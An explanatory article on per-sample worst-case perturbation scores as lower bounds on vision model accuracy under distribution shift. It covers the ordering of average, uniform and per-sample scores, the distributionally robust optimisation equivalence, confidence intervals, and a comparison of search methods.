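# Per-sample worst-case perturbation as a lower bound on vision model performance under distribution shift

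## What is a per-sample worst-case score?

A per-sample worst-case score measures how well a vision model performs when each test image is altered, within set limits, in the way that harms the model's performance most. The evaluator chooses a range of allowed changes, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees or shifts in colour, searches for the most harmful change to each image separately, and then scores the model on the altered images. Researchers use the score as a pessimistic estimate of how the model will perform in real use, where cameras tilt, lighting varies and lenses get dirty.

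A vision model is a program that takes an image as input and outputs some judgement about it: the name of the main object, the outline of a tumour, a map of the scratches on a machine part, the answer to a written question about a photograph. Developers fit the model's internal numbers to a large collection of example images, a process called training. To find out how good the result is, they keep other images back, have people record the right answer (the label) for each one, and compare the model's output with the labels. The images they kept back, with their labels, form a labelled test set, and accuracy is the share of them that the model gets right. For test images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a model $f$,

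$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

An accuracy of 90% applies to images like those in the test set. Test images often come from the same cameras, hospitals or cities as the training images, so the figure is a poor guide to accuracy on images from other sources. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten datasets for measuring this problem. On one of them, a model that classifies land use from satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa.

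Newer and much larger models have the same weakness. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine categories of everyday edits, including JPEG compression and brightness, and found that the models were generally not robust. It is also hard to guess which changes will hurt. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) gave nine current models multiple-choice questions about pictures. Darkening the pictures strongly, an obvious change, lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. An evaluator who picks test conditions by eye will therefore pick some of the wrong ones, which is a good reason to search for the harmful changes instead.

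### Distribution shift

The distribution of a set of images is, roughly, how often each kind of image turns up in it and with which label. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which someone tested a model and the data that the model meets in use. (Much of the literature, Koh and colleagues included, draws the comparison between training data and test data. For a bound on performance in use, the test set is the natural starting point, because that is where the evaluator measures.)

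Shifts come in several kinds. In covariate shift, the same scenes change in appearance, as when a model trained on daytime images is used at night (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*). The mix of scenes or classes can also change, for instance when a model receives far more pictures from one region than its test set contained. New kinds of object can appear, such as a bicycle in front of a system that learned to recognise only cars (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*). The meaning of the labels can change too, as when a factory tightens its standards and a scratch that passed inspection last year now counts as a defect.

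A covariate shift changes $p(x)$, the frequency of each image, but not $p(y \mid x)$, the label that goes with an image. A change in the meaning of labels alters $p(y \mid x)$ but not $p(x)$. Researchers agree more on these ideas than on their names. For example, Hodge and colleagues call the addition of a new class "label shift", while Wang and colleagues call it "semantic shift". The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) classifies both changes of artistic style and deliberately doctored images as covariate shift. That grouping matters here because editing a test photograph while keeping its label is an attempt to imitate a change of appearance.

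Such a change can have ordinary physical causes. Hodge and colleagues mention sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate, more fog than the designers anticipated, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain.

### The perturbation set

The perturbation set $T$ contains the changes to an image that the evaluator permits. Each member $t$ turns an image $x$ into an altered image $t(x)$. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) permitted rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image's size. *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (Stangl, Arvinte and colleagues, 2024), which studied the detection of manufacturing defects, permitted rotations of up to 90 degrees either way, shifts of hue, and limited shifts of saturation (the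 strength of the colours). A perturbation set can also use unedited images. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), the permitted versions of a video frame were nearby frames from the same video.

Every perturbation in the set $T$ must leave the recorded answer correct. A cracked hazelnut is still cracked after a quarter turn, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a model that outputs "9" has made no mistake. It is also convenient to include "no change" in $T$, because the worst-case scores then can't exceed the ordinary accuracy.

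### Three scores from one set

The average-case score is the accuracy averaged over perturbations that the evaluator draws at random or lists in advance:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim P}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(t(x_i)) = y_i]\right],$$

where $P$ states how often each perturbation in $T$ comes up. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to corruptions in this way. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, approximates it with 15 kinds of corruption, such as snow, motion blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity each.

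The uniform worst-case score is the accuracy under the single perturbation that hurts the model most when the evaluator applies it to every image alike:

$$A_{\text{uni}} = \min_{t \in T} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(t(x_i)) = y_i].$$

Saxena and colleagues report a figure of this type, the largest drop in accuracy over 133 settings. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models they tested, answered 90.2% of the questions correctly on clean pictures and lost 30.2 points under its worst setting, so its uniform worst-case score is 60.0%. Its average loss over all 133 settings was only about 2.5 points, based on the normalised figures in the same table.

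The per-sample worst-case score lets the perturbation differ from image to image:

$$A_{\text{ps}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{t \in T} \; \mathbf{1}[f(t(x_i)) = y_i].$$

The only change is that the minimum is now taken inside the sum, so an image counts as correct only if the model is right on every permitted version of it.

How much this matters is easiest to see in an invented case with five photographs and four permitted versions of each.

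| Photograph | Unchanged | Turned left | Turned right | Darkened | Right on all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 3 | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 4 | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

If each version is equally likely, the average-case score is 65%. The uniform worst-case score is 60%. The per-sample worst-case score is 20%, because each of the three changes makes the model get a different photograph wrong, and the per-sample score counts all three errors. If the three changes had made the model get only photograph 1 wrong, the uniform and per-sample scores would both have been 60%. For any model and any perturbation set, the per-sample score is at most the uniform score, which is at most the average-case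 score.

Papers do not always distinguish the two worst-case scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a formula for "adversarial robustness" with the minimum outside the probability, which taken literally means adding the same disturbance to every image, as in the uniform score. Research on adversarial attacks more often fits a disturbance to each image. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) describes this as a difference in scope between perturbations aimed at a single image and perturbations produced without reference to any particular image. Checking which score "worst-case accuracy" refers to is important because the gap between them can be as large as in the table.

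The worst version of an image also depends on the model. In the video study, the researchers chose the worst neighbouring frame separately for each model. For comparison, they also tested a fixed set containing, for each image, the neighbouring frame that the most models got wrong, and accuracy fell by less. To get a per-sample worst-case score, an evaluator therefore has to repeat the search for every new model, because even a well-chosen fixed set of difficult images is a milder test.

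### The procedure, one image at a time

Suppose the first test image is a photograph of a mug and the permitted changes are the ones Engstrom and colleagues used. The evaluator follows these steps.

1. List the permitted changes. Angles and shifts vary continuously, so a complete list is impossible, and Engstrom and colleagues used a grid of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts. That makes 775 versions of the mug.
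2. Run the model on each version and compare the output with the label "mug". The evaluator can record right or wrong, or else a loss, which is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer.
3. Keep the version with the worst result and set the others aside. For plain accuracy the evaluator can stop at the first error, since a wrong answer cannot get any worse.
4. Start again with the next image. Its worst version may lie at a quite different angle.
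5. When every image has its worst version, compute the score over all of those versions together.

With a loss $\mathcal{L}$ in place of right and wrong, steps 2 and 3 amount to finding, for image $i$,

$$t_i^{*} = \underset{t \in T}{\arg\max}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

For accuracy, the last step is just counting. Other measures need more care. Stangl and colleagues, for example, report the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model's scores rank defective pixels above sound ones. They compute this metric over the pooled pixels of all the images, so it has no per-image value to minimise. They therefore use a per-image loss to search for the worst version of each image, then compute the pooled metric once over all the worst versions.

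The procedure needs up to 7.75 million runs of the model for a test set of 10,000 images with 775 versions each. Engstrom and colleagues also used a search that needs fewer runs, called worst-of-k, which tries k random changes per image and keeps the most harmful one.

Neither search is certain to find the most harmful perturbation. For example, the most harmful angle for the mug may lie between two grid points. The true worst case is the most harmful perturbation in the set, while the found worst case is the most harmful one that the search tried. The found worst case is never more harmful than the true one, so a score computed from it is either equal to the true per-sample worst-case score or too high. Published scores nearly always use the found worst case.

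### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes from robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics older than modern vision models. A planner who knows only the range of some quantity chooses the decision whose worst outcome over that range is best. An engineer who sizes a beam for the heaviest permitted load reasons similarly. Applied to training, this gives two nested problems. The inner problem is to alter each training image to make the model's loss large, and the outer problem is to adjust the model to make its loss on the altered images small. A per-sample worst-case score keeps only the inner problem and leaves the model unchanged.

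Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to cause errors, made the opponent concrete. In the early work of 2014 and 2015, attackers mostly changed individual pixel values, under a cap on the total change. An attacker can tailor the changes to each image, so it made sense to score a model on the worst version of each image.

The obvious objection was that such finely tuned pixel patterns rarely occur unless an attacker makes them. Rotations and shifts do occur, because people do not hold cameras straight or centre every object. Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard with first observing, in 2015, that small rotations and shifts cause errors in neural networks on two sets of small images, and went on to measure the effect on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. ResNet-50, a network of the time, was 76% accurate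 on unaltered photographs, 63% under random rotations and shifts, and 31% when the grid search picked the worst combination for each photograph. These figures no longer describe current vision models, but the results showed that ordinary changes to a photograph can be harmful, since random changes lowered accuracy by 13 points without an attacker.

The video study went further by using unedited frames. Its best model still lost 14.4 points on one of two sets of videos when the researchers replaced each frame with the neighbouring frame on which the model performed worst.

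Stangl and colleagues applied the method to defect detection without assuming an attacker. They argue that the score approximates the worst conditions a system might meet over a long period of use, with every item presented in its own worst way, whether by accident or by intent, and they call it a lower performance bound. Real conditions should be easier on the model than the search, because no factory presents each hazelnut to the camera at the angle the model handles worst. But the search covers only the changes the evaluator chose to permit, applied to the images the evaluator had, and it may miss the worst of those changes. The score is therefore not always a lower bound on the model's performance in use.

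## Why is the score a lower bound, and on what?

The true per-sample worst-case score is a lower bound on the model's accuracy on the test images after each one undergoes some change from the perturbation set. This follows from arithmetic and holds for every model. Extending the bound to the images a model receives in use requires further assumptions, some of which can easily fail.

### The order of the three scores

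Write $c_i(t)$ for the result on image $i$ under perturbation $t$, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The lowest of an image's results cannot exceed any of its results, so for every image and every $t$ in $T$,

$$\min_{s \in T} c_i(s) \le c_i(t).$$

Now average both sides over the $N$ images. The left side becomes the per-sample worst-case score, and the right side becomes the accuracy under $t$. Since this holds for every $t$, it holds for the most harmful one, which gives $A_{\text{ps}} \le A_{\text{uni}}$. The average-case score is an average of accuracies, none of which is below $A_{\text{uni}}$, so it can't be below $A_{\text{uni}}$ either. The complete chain is

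$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{t \in T} c_i(t) \;\le\; \min_{t \in T} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i(t) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim P}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i(t)\right],$$

whatever weights $P$ the evaluator gives to the perturbations.

Here is a case with four images and three conditions.

| Image | A | B | C | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
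| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 100% | 25% |

With equal weights, the average-case score is (50 + 50 + 100)/3, or 66.7%. The uniform worst-case score is 50%, the accuracy under both A and B. The per-sample worst-case score is 25%, because the model gets only image 1 right under all three conditions.

The gap between 50% and 25% arises because the model fails on images 2 and 3 under different conditions. In general, the two worst-case scores are equal only when a single perturbation is the worst for every image.

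The derivation also holds when results are not just 0 or 1 but graded, such as the share of an image's pixels that the model labels correctly, provided that the final score is the mean over images. For a loss, where higher is worse, the inequalities reverse and the per-sample worst-case loss is an upper bound. Most of the theorems below concern losses.

### Changes that depend on the image

When a model is in use, conditions vary from image to image, and they may vary with what the image shows. For example, emergency hospital scans may be harder to read than routine ones and also more blurred, because staff take them in a hurry. A single perturbation applied to every image does not represent this variation.

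A rule $r$ does. It assigns to each image $i$ a perturbation $r(i)$ from $T$, and it may use anything to do so: the image, its label, the model's weaknesses, or a coin toss. The accuracy under the rule is the mean of the results $c_i(r(i))$. Since $r(i)$ is always one of the permitted perturbations, each of these results is at least the image's lowest result, and therefore

$$A_{\text{ps}} \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i(r(i)) \quad \text{for every rule } r.$$

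If the rule involves chance, the inequality holds for every way the coins can fall, and so also on average.

Four images and three conditions allow $3^4 = 81$ rules. The rule that assigns C to every image gives 100% accuracy. The lowest possible accuracy is 25%, because the model is right about image 1 under all three conditions. Six rules give 25%, by assigning A to image 2, B to image 3, either A or B to image 4, and any condition to image 1. The bound of 25% is therefore tight, meaning that no higher bound holds for all 81 rules. The uniform score of 50% is not a lower bound when conditions can differ between images, because these six rules give a lower accuracy.

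For pass/fail results, a worst rule always exists, even if the perturbation set is infinite, because the model either fails on some permitted version of an image or fails on none. A loss may approach an upper limit without reaching it, in which case some rules come arbitrarily close to the bound.

### Exchanging the minimum and the mean

The per-sample score is a lower bound for every rule, and some rule attains it. Together these facts give an equality,

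$$\min_{r}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i(r(i)) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{t \in T} c_i(t).$$

On the left, an imaginary opponent picks the most harmful plan for the whole test set. On the right, the evaluator solves one small problem for each image and averages the answers. The two sides are equal because the choice for one image does not restrict the choice for another. This equality also makes the score computable. With 775 versions of each of 10,000 images, there are $775^{10{,}000}$ possible plans, but the evaluator finds the worst one by searching one image at a time.

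If the population of images is infinite, the mean becomes an expectation and the exchange needs a proof. The standard proof uses a theorem of Rockafellar and Wets, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates for work on adversarial examples. The theorem requires a finite expectation, a "decomposable" class of rules, and a "normal" integrand. A loss meets the last condition if it varies continuously with the perturbation and measurably with the image. Under these conditions, a rule attains the minimum exactly when it picks a worst perturbation for all images except a set of probability zero.

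Decomposability is the condition that matters in practice. Roughly, a class of rules is decomposable if following one of its rules on some images and another on the rest always gives a rule that is also in the class. According to *Foundations of Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021), the exchange holds as an inequality for classes of measurable rules in general, and decomposability (with a measurability condition) turns it into an equality. The class of rules that treat every image alike is not decomposable. It contains "A for everything" and "B for everything", but not the rule that uses A for image 2 and B for image 3. This is why the uniform score in the example stays at 50%.

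Chancelier, De Lara and Tran (2021), in *Minimization Interchange Theorem on Posets*, credit Giner with a necessary and sufficient condition for the exchange. Any finite list of rules from the class gives a lowest result for each image. The exchange holds if and only if, for every such list, rules in the class can bring the mean down to the mean of those lowest results, or arbitrarily close to it. The uniform rules fail this condition with a list of two, because the lower of the results under A and B on each image averages 25%, while no uniform rule brings the mean below 50%.

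Conditions are often neither independent for every image nor identical for all of them. Suppose each factory has one fixed camera, so all its pictures share the same tilt. The per-sample score is still a lower bound, but it allows for combinations that can't happen. If images 2 and 3 came from the same factory, the model would be right about at least one of them, and accuracy could not fall below 50%. An evaluator who knows about such a constraint can take the minimum for each factory instead of each image, which gives a bound that is at least as high as the per-sample score and often higher.

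### The worst distribution within reach

In distributionally robust optimization, the opponent alters the distribution instead of individual images, and the quantity of interest is the model's worst expected loss over a stated set of distributions. For one particular set, this gives the same number as altering the images.

That set is the ∞-Wasserstein ball. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives the informal definition: a distribution $Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ if one can produce $Q$ from $P$ by moving each point at most $\varepsilon$. Formally,

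$$W_\infty(P, Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \underset{(x,x') \sim \gamma}{\text{ess sup}}\; d(x, x'),$$

where $d$ is a distance between images and $\gamma$ runs over all ways of pairing the points of $P$ with the points of $Q$. The essential supremum is the largest distance in the pairing, leaving out pairs of total probability zero. The equivalence, for a loss $\ell$, is

$$\sup_{Q:\, W_\infty(P,Q) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\ell(x)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} \ell(x')\Big].$$

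The left side is the expected loss under the worst distribution in the ball, and the right side is the per-sample worst-case loss when every change of length at most $\varepsilon$ is permitted.

The proof first pairs each point $x'$ of any $Q$ in the ball with the point $x$ it came from, at most $\varepsilon$ away. The loss at $x'$ cannot exceed the highest loss within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so after averaging, the left side is at most the right side. The proof then uses the worst rule to move every point $x$ to the place within $\varepsilon$ where the loss is highest. The new distribution is in the ball, and its expected loss equals the right side.

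The only difficulties in proving the result are in the technical conditions, and several papers prove it under different ones. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) assumes that the space of inputs is compact (in practice, closed and bounded, as pixel values are) and that the loss is upper semicontinuous, meaning that it takes the higher value wherever it jumps. Under these assumptions, a worst-case map exists and attains the bound. The survey credits Gao and colleagues with the first version, in 2017, for discrete distributions. That version already covers an evaluator's score, because a finite test set is a discrete distribution.

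Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, compare four definitions of worst-case loss that other researchers had used more or less interchangeably. The definitions use the worst point near each input, the worst fixed rule, the worst random rule, and the worst distribution in an ∞-Wasserstein ball. Pydi and Jog prove that all four are equal if the loss is upper semicontinuous. For pass/fail results with two classes, they only need the set of images that the model puts in a given class to be a Borel set, as any set likely to arise in practice is, and again some fixed rule attains the bound. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the per-point and distributional versions are equal for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, which includes pass/fail results with any number of classes.

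Pass/fail results can also easily be made semicontinuous. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2023) count an image as correct only if the right class has strictly the highest output, so a tie is an error. If the model's outputs vary continuously with the image, any image on the boundary between right and wrong answers therefore counts as an error, as upper semicontinuity requires.

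Turning a photograph by ten degrees changes most of its pixels, so a ball in pixel distance large enough to contain the turned photograph would also contain a great many other pictures. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes a ball by a transport cost, which is 0 for moves up to the permitted length and 1 for longer moves, and admits only distributions that can be reached at a total cost of zero. The same method can handle rotations if the cost is set to 0 for moving an image to one of its permitted versions and to 1 for moving it anywhere else. With a finite test set and pass/fail results, no further theory is needed, since the argument about rules proves the equality directly.

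The distributional version makes it easier to see which shifts the score covers. It covers those that carry every image a limited way from where it started, by any pattern. A limit on the average movement would admit more shifts, because, as Bai and colleagues point out, an opponent could spend little on images close to an error and more on the rest, so the per-sample score is no bound there. (Results on average movement, such as the one that Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, prove for distributions with identical label frequencies, concern other quantities.)

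### What has to be true in use

For the score to be a lower bound on performance in use, five conditions have to hold.

1. The real change to each image lies in the perturbation set. A set that contains rotations and darkenings only separately does not contain a picture that is both tilted and dark.
2. The search found the true worst case for each image. Otherwise the score may be too high to serve as a bound.
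3. The recorded label is still correct after the change.
4. The mix of underlying scenes is the same in use as in the test set. If every scene in use resembled image 4, condition A would bring accuracy down to 0%, far below the bound of 25%.
5. The metric is a mean of per-image scores, which the area under the ROC curve over pooled pixels, for instance, is not.

If some perturbations change the correct label, the score can be too high as well as too low. Suppose the perturbation set includes half turns, and an inverted handwritten 6 is still labelled "6". A model that correctly outputs "9" for it is marked wrong, so its score is too low. A model that outputs "6" at every angle is always marked right, even though it is wrong about every inverted 6 that people would read as a 9. Its score is too high to be a lower bound.

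Theorists distinguish two definitions of worst-case error that differ on this point. *Constant-in-the-ball* risk, which *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) identifies with the usual pass/fail definition, compares the output on the altered image with the original label. *Exact-in-the-ball* risk compares it with the correct label of the altered image. The per-sample score uses the constant definition because the evaluator has only the original labels. As Pydi and Jog remark, even a perfect classifier can then have a positive worst-case error. The error can be zero only if images of different classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise some picture may lie within $\varepsilon$ of images from two classes, and no single output can match both labels.

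Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, avoid the problem by permitting only "consistent" perturbations, which do not change the correct answer. They study linear models where the correct answer depends on the input along a single direction, so they permit only perturbations at right angles to that direction. They also note that robustness to these perturbations implies robustness to bounded shifts of the mean of the inputs. This follows from the chain of inequalities, because the mean can be shifted by adding the same vector to every input, which is a uniform perturbation. With real photographs, nobody knows which directions leave the correct answer unchanged, so the evaluator has to judge by eye whether a label is still correct.

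A few breaches on individual images do limited damage. One image can change the mean of $N$ pass/fail results by at most $1/N$. If a share $q$ of the images in use undergo changes from outside the perturbation set, and everything else holds, accuracy is at least

$$A_{\text{ps}} - q.$$

If the true score is 60% and 5% of images have changes outside the set, the model is still right on at least 55% of images. The evaluator can also subtract the share of images on which the search missed a failure and the share whose labels no longer hold after the change. This is useful only if the evaluator knows roughly how large these shares are, which for changes outside the set usually means inspecting images from real use.

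### From the test set to the population

A test set is a sample, and another sample from the same source would have given a somewhat different score. This uncertainty is easy to calculate for the per-sample score on a pass/fail task. An image passes only if the model is right on every version the evaluator tries, so each image contributes one result no matter how many versions there are. If the images are independent draws from the population, the number $k$ that pass out of $n$ follows a binomial distribution.

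The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934, turns $k$ and $n$ into limits on the survival rate in the population. For 95% confidence, the lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more survivors would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p_L^{\,j} (1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p_U^{\,j} (1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.025.$$

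If 600 of 1,000 images survive, the 95% confidence limits are 56.9% and 63.1%. An evaluator who only wants a lower bound can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side, which raises the lower limit to 57.4%. The method uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation, so the confidence is at least 95% for any sample size.

The 775 versions of a photograph count as one trial, not 775. An evaluator who entered 775,000 results for 1,000 photographs would get a confidence interval that is far too narrow. It would also be for the wrong quantity, because the proportion of correct answers over all versions is an average-case score. A random search such as worst-of-k can also be used, as long as it makes fresh draws for each image.

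To compute the uniform worst-case score, the evaluator compares each perturbation's accuracy over the whole test set and takes the lowest. The lowest of many noisy accuracies tends to be low partly by chance, and the binomial calculation does not account for this selection. The calculation still applies to the per-sample score because the evaluator selects the worst perturbation separately for each image, so each image still gives one result.

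The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of test images. Its lower end, 57.4%, is a lower bound on how often this particular search finds no failure on images from the same source. If the search misses failures, the lower bound on true worst-case performance is lower by an unknown amount, and testing more images will not correct the error.

The interval is invalid if the images are correlated, as with neighbouring frames of one video, several scans of one patient, or repeated photographs of one machine part. Suppose the 1,000 images are ten photographs of each of 100 parts, and the ten photographs of a part always survive or fail together. The evaluator then has only 100 independent results. If 60 of the 100 parts survive, the 95% interval runs from 49.7% to 69.7%, more than three times as wide as before. Real correlations are usually weaker, so the correct width lies between these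 two.

One remedy is to pick one photograph of each part at random and discard the others. Another is to count a part as a survivor only if all ten of its photographs survive. If every part has the same number of photographs, the share of surviving parts can't exceed the share of surviving photographs, so a lower limit for parts is also a lower limit for photographs, though it may be lower than necessary. Both remedies require the parts to be independent, and a hundred parts from one faulty batch may not be, since they may all fail for the same reason.

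The calculation also assumes that the evaluator chose the model, the perturbation set and the search before seeing the results. If someone scores twenty models on the same 1,000 images and reports only the best, that model will tend to have scored well partly by chance, and its interval will be too high.

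## How is the worst perturbation found, and what if the search misses it?

A score computed from the worst cases the search finds can be too high. The size of the error depends on the search method, the number of runs per image, and how rare the failures are.

### Four search methods

Three numbers describe how a photograph is rotated and shifted: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. The methods differ in how they choose these numbers, and the computation they need is measured in model runs per image.

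Grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced values, which takes 775 model runs per image on the 5 by 5 by 31 grid of Engstrom and colleagues. Each additional parameter multiplies the number of runs. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) also allows shearing and separate horizontal and vertical stretching, for a total of six parameters. With only five values for each of the three new parameters, the grid would have 775 × 5³ = 96,875 points.

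Worst-of-k costs k runs per image, one for each random draw, however many parameters there are.

Gradient ascent needs access to the inside of the model. The evaluator starts from random parameter values $\phi_0$ and calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. This is the gradient, and it gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The evaluator takes a small step in that direction, moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge, and repeats:

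$$\phi_{s+1} = \Pi_T\big(\phi_s + \eta\, \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(f(t_{\phi_s}(x)), y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $\Pi_T$ is the move back into range. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps, with a step size of 1% of each parameter's range. That costs 200 runs per image plus 200 gradient calculations, each of which takes about as long as a run or longer.

Black-box optimization also learns from earlier results, but it only needs the model's outputs. The simplest version that Barbany Mayor tested is an evolution strategy with these steps:

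1. Start with the unaltered image and choose a spread σ.
2. Draw a new perturbation from a normal distribution with spread σ around the current one. If it falls outside the perturbation set, draw again.
3. Run the model. If the result is at least as bad as before, move to the new perturbation and multiply σ by 1.5.
4. Otherwise stay at the current perturbation and divide σ by about 1.1.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

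Each round costs one run. Barbany Mayor tried 10 and 100 rounds per image.

Gradient ascent and black-box optimization use a loss to guide the search, because knowing only whether the model is right or wrong doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to an error. But the model can be right on the version with the highest loss and wrong on another. For example, a model might give the correct class a probability of 0.40 on one version and two other classes 0.30 each. It is right, with a loss of −ln 0.40 = 0.92. On another version it gives the correct class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.55. It is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An evaluator who kept only the version with the highest loss would count this image as a success. Barbany Mayor avoids this by ranking any error above any right answer and using the loss only to break ties.

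### Which way the error goes

Let $S_i$ be the perturbations that the search tried on image $i$. They are only part of the perturbation set $T$, and the lowest result over part of a set can't be below the lowest result over the whole set. With $c_i(t)$ again equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{t \in S_i} c_i(t) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{t \in T} c_i(t) = A_{\text{ps}}.$$

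The left side is the score from the worst cases found, so an incomplete search gives an upper bound on the true per-sample worst-case score. The difference between the two sides is the share of images on which the model passes everything the search tried but fails on another permitted perturbation. Further runs can lower this score but not raise it. Results from different search methods can be combined by counting an image as a pass only if the model passes it in every search.

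On the test images, the score under the worst perturbations found is still a lower bound on accuracy under any perturbation the search tested. Accuracy could fall below that score under others, such as angles between two grid points.

This explains why two papers seem to contradict each other. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, call the score from a gradient search "a very loose upper bound on the adversarial accuracy". Stangl and colleagues, in their study of defect detection, call the same kind of figure a lower performance bound. The first statement is about the true worst-case score, and the second is about performance in use. The found score is at least as high as the true worst-case score. Performance in use is too, if the perturbation set covers the real changes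 and the other conditions hold. The found score may therefore still be higher than performance in use.

Suppose the true worst-case score is 31%, but the search finds 48%. If real conditions resemble random perturbations, accuracy in use might be 63%, safely above the score the search found. If real conditions resemble the perturbations the model handles poorly, accuracy might be 40%, and the 48% score is too optimistic. The term "lower bound on performance" is therefore correct when the search is complete. Applying it to an incomplete search assumes that real conditions are milder than the worst ones found, which is often plausible but not mathematically guaranteed.

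### A comparison of search methods

Engstrom and colleagues compared three of the four methods on the same networks, so their results show how much the choice of method matters. Besides ImageNet, they used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The table gives the accuracy of the networks with standard training.

| Search | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
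|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 75.96% | 92.62% | 99.31% |
| One random perturbation | 63.39% | 60.93% | 94.23% |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 63.12% | 62.69% | 79.84% |
| Worst-of-10 | 47.83% | 20.13% | 73.32% |
| Grid search, 775 points | 31.42% | 2.80% | 26.02% |

Using gradient ascent would have given a worst-case accuracy of 62.69% for a CIFAR-10 network that classified only 2.80% of the images correctly under every perturbation in the grid. At finding errors, 200 gradient steps were barely better than one random perturbation on ImageNet and slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

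Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift to find out why. The plots show many separate peaks, most of them low. Gradient ascent climbs the nearest peak and stays there, even if a much higher one is a few degrees away. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. As a photograph turns, an ImageNet network's prediction can also change from right to wrong and back several times. Gradient methods work much better for changes to individual pixels, where earlier research found that the peaks are about equally high. Restarting from several random points, as Stangl and colleagues did, helps because each start may lead to a different peak, but it multiplies the computation.

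Worst-of-10 does so well with so few runs because a significant fraction of images in the study failed at 20% or more of the grid points, and ten random draws are likely to find at least one of those failures. Most images, though, had only a few harmful grid points.

Searching combinations of shifts and rotations also matters. On MNIST, a grid of only shifts lowered accuracy by 9.51 points, a grid of only rotations by 28.33 points, and the joint grid by 73.29 points. Even if the first two grids caused failures on entirely different digits, their separate drops would add up to only 37.84 points. So at least 35 of every 100 digits were classified correctly under every shift alone and every rotation alone on the grid, and misclassified only when both were applied.

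A weak search can even rank models in the wrong order. Engstrom and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial pixel changes. Its accuracy was slightly below the standard network's under worst-of-10 (19.38% versus 20.13%) but more than twice as high under grid search (6.02% versus 2.80%).

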